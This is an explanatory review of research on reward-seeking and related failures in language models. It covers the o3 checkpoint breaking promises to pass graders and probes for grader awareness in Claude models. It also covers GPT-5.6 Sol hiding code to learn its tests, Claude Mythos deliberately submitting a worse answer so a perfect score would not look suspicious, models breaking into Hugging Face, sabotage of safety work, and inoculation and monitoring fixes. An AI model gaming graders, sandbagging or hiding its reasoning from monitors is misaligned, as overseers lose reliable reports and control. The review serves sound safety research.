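Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a model can reliably earn high reward without having any concept of reward. Training strengthens whatever computations led to rewarded actions, and the model can form these habits without representing or wanting reward. *Physics of RL* accepts this point and gives the extreme case of a model that has memorized a good action for every training task, and so would score perfectly without thinking about anything. A comment on the forum post *Models don't get reward* likewise points out that a model may not be trying to maximize anything, and that if it does come to pursue a goal, that goal need not be reward.

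The argument shows that reward-seeking is not inevitable. It is consistent with the example of the boat that circled for points and with Wang and Huang's equilibrium theorem, which doesn't assume that a model has any representation of the score.

However, habits alone don't easily explain the late o3 checkpoint's behavior. A habit of breaking promises to finish tasks should persist when a model learns a new fact about its grader. In the late checkpoint, a new belief about the grader cut the rate of promise-breaking to 9%, and believing that the leadership wanted the opposite did not keep the rate high. Training apparently made the model's behavior depend on what it believed the grader rewards, a result that Turner argues training need not produce.

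The experiment doesn't show why the model wants to please the grader, because all the results fit either of two motives. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to its weights. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers the first motive more likely for current models and the second much more worrying, because a model with another aim would have no reason to behave well once graders lost their power over it.

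### Signs of the grader inside Claude

If reward-seeking involves representing the grader, that representation should be detectable in a model's activations. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, its reports on new models, which Højmark and colleagues summarize. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness even though the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. For Claude Fable 5, probes distinguished tasks with easily exploited graders from those with graders that were harder to exploit, and the distinction grew during training.

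A model can be aware of a grader without seeking its approval. The probes may also have detected some other difference between the two kinds of task.

Steering provides better evidence. When Anthropic steered Fable 5 against its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward on training tasks, so the representation does contribute to its behavior. But most of the changes were superficial, such as fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. Anthropic saw no serious new misbehavior when it suppressed the representation, which was less active in ordinary use than in training.

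This is a partial success on the removal test, because part of what the model does to satisfy its grader depends on a pattern that engineers can turn down. Nobody has shown that turning it down would make a model keep a promise when its grader would reward breaking it, and the o3 study did not examine the internals of its checkpoints.

### Reward-seeking in released models

The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so their behavior is not evidence of how the released o3 behaves. Other evidence comes from finished models. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, already favored the grader by an average of 33 points on one measure. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass. METR detected a higher rate of cheating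 in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

This kind of cheating is reward hacking, and a model could do it from habit. Habit is a weaker explanation for a case Anthropic reported, in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". To do this, the model had to consider what an evaluator would think.

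Meinke believes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, meaning that different training runs tend to produce this trait. As an example of the danger, Meinke cites models that broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, to get a high score. Training had surely never rewarded that act, so the models must have generalized from something broader than a list of rewarded actions. The result on Olmo suggests that "convergently" is too strong for reinforcement learning in general, though it may be accurate for the largest companies' training. The trait also varies with the situation. A model might think about graders when it writes code, where tests are usually visible, but rarely in ordinary conversation.

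### An aberration or a new default

Reward-seeking looks like an aberration when judged by what developers want. They wanted o3 to solve problems honestly, but the late checkpoint would break a promise in order to pass a test. Reward-seeking also departs from the behavior of the base model, which was never trained with a grader.

Reward-seeking looks much more like a default when judged by what training selects for. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model scores as well as one that does the task for its own sake, so training doesn't select against the trait. When the two conflict, a model that does what the grader rewards scores higher. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* notes that developers cannot reward a model for not trying to get rewards. At most, they can reduce the conflict, for instance by telling the model during training that the rewarded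 behavior is what they want.

The theory predicts reward-seeking only under conditions that may not hold, so it isn't inevitable. The theory also doesn't predict how much reward-seeking a given training run will produce. Reward-seeking could be learned in training and still depend on a separable mechanism, and the steering results for Fable 5 suggest that at least part of one exists. If so, reward-seeking would resemble the railway chatbot's apologies, which an engineer could delete but further training on the same ratings would restore.

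Reward-seeking is harder to see than the apologies, which were visible to passengers. A model that expects its grader to reward honesty will be honest whenever it thinks a grader is present, including on tests of honesty. A developer who finds such a model lying and trains it on more honesty tests may teach it only that those tests reward honesty.

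## Fixes and training effects that cross from one failure to another

A developer who trains a model on honesty tests hopes it will also become more honest in situations nobody tests. Most of the fixes described so far target a single failure. Giving a model credit for abstaining reduces fabrication, and linking harm recognition to refusal makes jailbreaks less effective. The researchers who developed these fixes mostly measured only the failure they meant to reduce.

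Measuring how a fix for one failure affects the others gives evidence about whether they share a cause. Weakening a cause shared by two failures should reduce both, but if their causes are separate, fixing one should not change the other. The over-compliance hypothesis, for example, implies that a fix for sycophancy will also reduce fabrication.

This reasoning can go wrong in two ways. A model that refuses every request will neither fabricate nor help with a jailbreak, even if the two failures have different causes. And a fix may be too weak or too narrow to reduce a second failure that has the same cause.

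### Steering against one failure at a time

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three small models and measured what else changed. They removed the refusal direction, or steered against hallucination or social bias, then tested many other behaviors. They measured the gain on the target as

effectiveness = average of (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

and the side effects as

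entanglement = √(average of (new score − old score)²)

where the second average covers the tests of other behaviors. If steering raises a hallucination score from 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, it closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so its effectiveness is 0.25. If three other scores change by 0.1, −0.2 and 0, the entanglement is about 0.13. Squaring the changes makes an improvement count as much as a decline.

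All five steering methods had substantial side effects. Social behaviors, which include sycophancy, were the most vulnerable, with declines of up to 76%. Removing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted models' political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left.

A shared cause should push a second behavior in the same direction each time, so the inconsistent political shifts look more like a general disturbance to the model than a link between fabrication and politics. Siu and colleagues make no claim about what caused the side effects. The cause may not matter to an engineer, because a fix that makes a model more sycophantic is a problem either way.

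Other researchers have tried to keep two repairs apart. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, gave models patient records and had users dispute them. In one case, the record gave a blood value of 4.2 mmol/L, the user claimed it was 6.2, and the unsteered model agreed and recommended treatment. The researchers calculated one direction against hallucination, *d*(H), and another against sycophancy, *d*(S). The steered activations are

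*h* + *a*(H) × *g*(H) × *d*(H) + *a*(S) × *g*(S) × *d*(S)

where each *a* is a fixed strength and each *g* is a detector's reading between 0 and 1. The detectors look for false claims and for pressure in the user's latest message. If both read 0, the model runs unchanged.

The unsteered 4-billion-parameter model gave in during 570 of 600 conversations in which users kept pressuring it, and steering made it hold out longer in 551 of those. The two directions acted on largely different attention heads. The separation between the two sets of heads was 97.6 in this model and 85.7 in a larger one, on a scale where 100 means no overlap. But the researchers kept only a few heads for each behavior, and two small sets will rarely overlap much even if the behaviors have much in common.

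The paper's tests for hallucination and sycophancy were also similar. In its example of a hallucination question, the user says that the record lists a different hospital department and that the model's answer is wrong. In the sycophancy example, the user names the same department and demands agreement. Both tests measure whether a model gives in to a user, so they reveal little about a model that invents facts, such as a birthday.

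### One recipe for sycophancy and hallucination

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, using one procedure for many traits. An engineer first describes the trait in ordinary language. A model then answers questions under instructions that call for the trait and others that oppose it, and the vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), engineers can use the vectors to monitor a trait, or subtract them to suppress a trait that further training has introduced.

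*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) lists instructions of this kind. Those meant to bring out hallucination tell the model to make up a plausible answer when it doesn't know something, or to give precise-sounding dates and statistics when it is unsure. Those meant to bring out sycophancy tell it to match the user's opinions or to flatter the user often.

The wording of the instructions limits what we can learn from the vectors about causes. A model that invents facts because it was instructed to may be in a different state from one that guesses without being asked. Lie detectors have the same problem. The sycophancy instructions also mix agreement with praise, so a vector that suppresses both wouldn't show that the two share a mechanism.

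### When learning one failure teaches others

Training can spread failures as well as fix them. Jain and colleagues cite Denison and colleagues (2024) as placing sycophancy within a broader range of reward-driven misbehavior. If the milder and more serious kinds of misbehavior are connected, a model that learns to flatter might also be more likely to tamper with its own reward.

Training a model on reward hacking can also cause other failures. Taylor and colleagues built *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), a set of training examples in which an assistant games harmless tasks. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues retrained a model on these examples in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) and found that it also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Similar examples without the hacks did not have this effect. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault leads to general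 misbehavior. They first observed it in models trained to write insecure code, some of which began to promote anti-human views.

Training examples can cause misalignment without showing anything harmful. Tan and colleagues trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too became somewhat misaligned. They suggest that the model perceives ill intent in the examples and moves away from its usual helpful character. If they are right, training on reward hacks leads to other misbehavior because of what the hacks imply about the assistant, not because hacking and other misbehavior share the same mechanisms.

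Misbehavior also spreads from one kind to another in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues taught models facts about reward hacks, then trained them on tasks that allowed hacking. At about the time the models learned to exploit the score, they began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety work. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't show what the behaviors have in common.

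Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, measured how often training on one kind of data makes other failures worse. They trained 17 models on 32 data sets and tested for 16 failures, including sycophancy and reward hacking, with 200 multiple-choice questions for each. They counted an increase only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift after training on harmless data. Among the five strongest models, tested on held-out data sets, about 22% of the combinations of model, data set and failure showed an increase. The 32 data sets included harmless ones and mixtures with only 10% bad examples, so the rate is probably higher for plainly bad data.

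The data mattered more than the model or the type of failure. An AI auditor read each data set and rated how coherently it pushed a model toward each failure. A data set's highest rating for any failure correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that increased. This fits the idea that a strong, consistent fault changes the model's general character.

It also allows some prediction before training. A forecaster that combined the auditor's ratings with past results and the model's existing failure rate had an AUROC of 0.80, while leading models that gave their own estimates scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Removing examples flagged by the method from a real training set usually lowered the rate of misaligned multiple-choice answers, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

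### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on flawed examples without teaching it the flaw as a general habit. Suppose a developer has a set of programming solutions that pass the one visible test by returning a fixed value. The developer adds an instruction to each training prompt that asks for this kind of solution, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", and then trains the model on the unchanged solutions as usual. When people later use the model, their prompts don't contain the instruction.

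Wichers and colleagues explain the effect by how much the model has left to learn. Suppose a model hacks 1% of the time when given an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time when told to hack. If its only options are to hack or not, each training example of a hack raises the log-odds of hacking in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the current probability of a hack. This factor is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.10 with it, so an inoculated example raises the log-odds about a tenth as much.

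Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on a base model, Qwen 2 7B, which they trained only on hacked solutions. Inoculated versions hacked less and wrote correct programs more often than a version trained on the same solutions without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training, probably because the examples still taught it code syntax and how to follow a request.

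One result from the Qwen model doesn't fit this explanation. None of the instructions made the untrained model hack, apparently because a base model follows instructions poorly, so the instructions should not have made the examples easier to predict. In the other cases, instructions that brought out more of the bad behavior before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

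In a second experiment, on sycophancy, the researchers trained the small model Gemma 2B on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a solution that was always right and the assistant praised it. Without inoculation, the model learned to confirm wrong solutions as well. Most of the inoculation instructions, which told the model to treat the user's solution as correct, reduced this, though they usually made the model slightly less accurate on the arithmetic. The wording mattered a great deal, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

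Instructions to praise the user reduced praise in the trained model's replies, but most of them left its agreement with wrong solutions unchanged or increased it. Fixing one form of sycophancy thus did not fix another, as in the steering experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues.

Tan and colleagues used inoculation against the broader effects of reward hacking. When they added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, the resulting models were much less misaligned in general. The same sentence also worked for the insecure code and the unpopular tastes. The models still showed the narrow behavior they had learned from the examples when tested without the sentence.

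A model can therefore reward hack without misbehaving more generally. If one mechanism produced both, a single added sentence would probably not suppress the general misbehavior while leaving the reward hacking in place. It seems more likely that the model draws a conclusion about its own character from the examples, and that the sentence offers another explanation for them.

A further experiment supports the idea that the instruction works through its meaning. Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after this training.

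Inoculation also has side effects and limits:

- An inoculated model can still misbehave when a prompt asks for it. Telling Tan and colleagues' models that they write insecure code brought back broad misalignment, although no training prompt had used those words.
- In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave on request. One of them, Qwen 2.5, also complied more often with other harmful requests, while two others complied slightly less.
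- In early experiments, the protection weakened as training went on.
- The developer has to know which behavior to ask for.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports another difficulty with instructions, which often fail to bring out the bad behavior at all, possibly because the model refuses them. Persona vectors can avoid this problem because the model doesn't have to obey a written instruction. Engineers add the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations during training and remove it afterwards. Wichers and colleagues regard this as a variant of inoculation.

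Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation only on fixed examples. Azarbal and colleagues reported in 2025 that a similar method reduced reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues also used such a method to reduce the broader misalignment that came from reward hacking.

Developers who see a failure as default behavior usually change what training rewards. Inoculation instead keeps the flawed examples and changes the requests in them so that the flawed answers become correct responses. This is useful when a developer can describe a flaw in the data but can't practically correct every example.

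### Rewarding good behavior in one field and testing it in others

If bad behavior spreads from narrow training, good behavior might spread too. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with conversations designed around 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. In one, a user writing about turmeric and Crohn's disease asks whether a study the assistant cited earlier is real. A good reply retracts the claim and doesn't invent another citation.

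These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. The researchers compared the resulting model with one trained with the same amount of computation on the standard mixture alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

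The most informative version used only conversations about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, including tests of deception and reward hacking. It scored 0.40 for avoiding hacks on impossible coding tasks, compared with 0.14 for the standard model. Coding and medicine share little subject matter, so the model must have learned something more general than how to answer medical questions.

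The reward seems to have mattered more than the conversations. Rewarding the traits improved results on seven of the 10 tests the researchers checked. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, there was no significant improvement on any of the 10.

The new model also refused more often, in 23.9% of replies on the alignment tests (up from 13.2%) and 2.7% in ordinary conversation (up from 1.5%). The extra refusals account for only part of the gains, because the new model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only questions that neither model had refused.

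The new model also resisted some attempts to make it behave badly. When a prompt told the models to play a careless medical adviser, the standard model's average score on five health tests fell by 0.25 and the new model's by 0.12. Both models responded about equally well to a prompt asking for careful advice.

The gains did not extend to every measure of reward hacking. In a separate analysis of impossible coding tasks, the rate of misaligned behavior was 49.7% for the standard model and 47.3% for the one trained on all 15 traits. Deceptive use of software tools fell more, from 91.3% to 67.8%.

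The o3 experiments suggest that the model may instead have made these gains by learning what graders of such tests reward. The researchers tried to check this with 16 tests drawn from real use of OpenAI's products. The new model did better on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points. These tests may have left less room for improvement, or part of the larger gain on other tests may depend on the model recognizing that it is being tested. Tests built from real conversations make such recognition less likely but can't rule it out.

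These results may not mean that the failures share a cause. Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared 13 existing OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests. If one underlying trait produced most failures, a model that did well on one test would usually do well on the others. But the average correlation between tests was only 0.11, and it fell to 0.06 after the researchers allowed for general ability. Even two tests of reward hacking did not agree closely.

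Training can bring broad gains even when the correlation is weak. Students' grades in music and chemistry may be only weakly related, yet more sleep could improve both. Similarly, the training may have strengthened something that helps with many tasks, such as a habit of reporting honestly, even though existing models differ mainly for other reasons. Health-only training still rewards honesty, so the result is better evidence that honesty carries over between subjects than that fabrication and reward hacking share a cause.

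### Editing, monitoring and retraining

Someone who sees a failure as an aberration will be inclined to edit the model. Steering can take effect immediately, and an engineer can undo it just as quickly. But the mechanism behind the failure must be separate enough from others to change safely, and Siu and colleagues' results show how easily other behaviors can change with it. If training selected for the failure, further training may also bring it back.

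Retraining suits a failure that training produced. It can change what a model does without anyone having to find the part responsible. Its effects can also spread much further than the developer intended, for better or worse, so testing only for the target failure isn't enough. For example, if a fix for reward hacking also made a model comply with more harmful requests, a coding test would show only the improvement.

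Monitoring requires less knowledge of causes, because a monitor needs only a signal that accompanies the failure, whether that signal comes from a fault or from something training rewarded. The monitor can then stop a reply or send it to a person for review, but it doesn't make the model less likely to fail again.

Developers have often relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but this may become less informative. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned toward monitors that read activations directly. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

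Some of these tools translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first turns activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Such a monitor could therefore help detect reward-seeking, which a model's replies may not reveal.

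Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

One reason for caution is that the translators' training score measures how well the activations can be rebuilt and does not directly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to understand. The score is a proxy for what the developers want from the monitor, just as a test score is a proxy for what they want from the model being monitored. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training anyway, and they confirmed their main findings with other methods. But a description could still help the second copy rebuild the activations while misleading a human reader.
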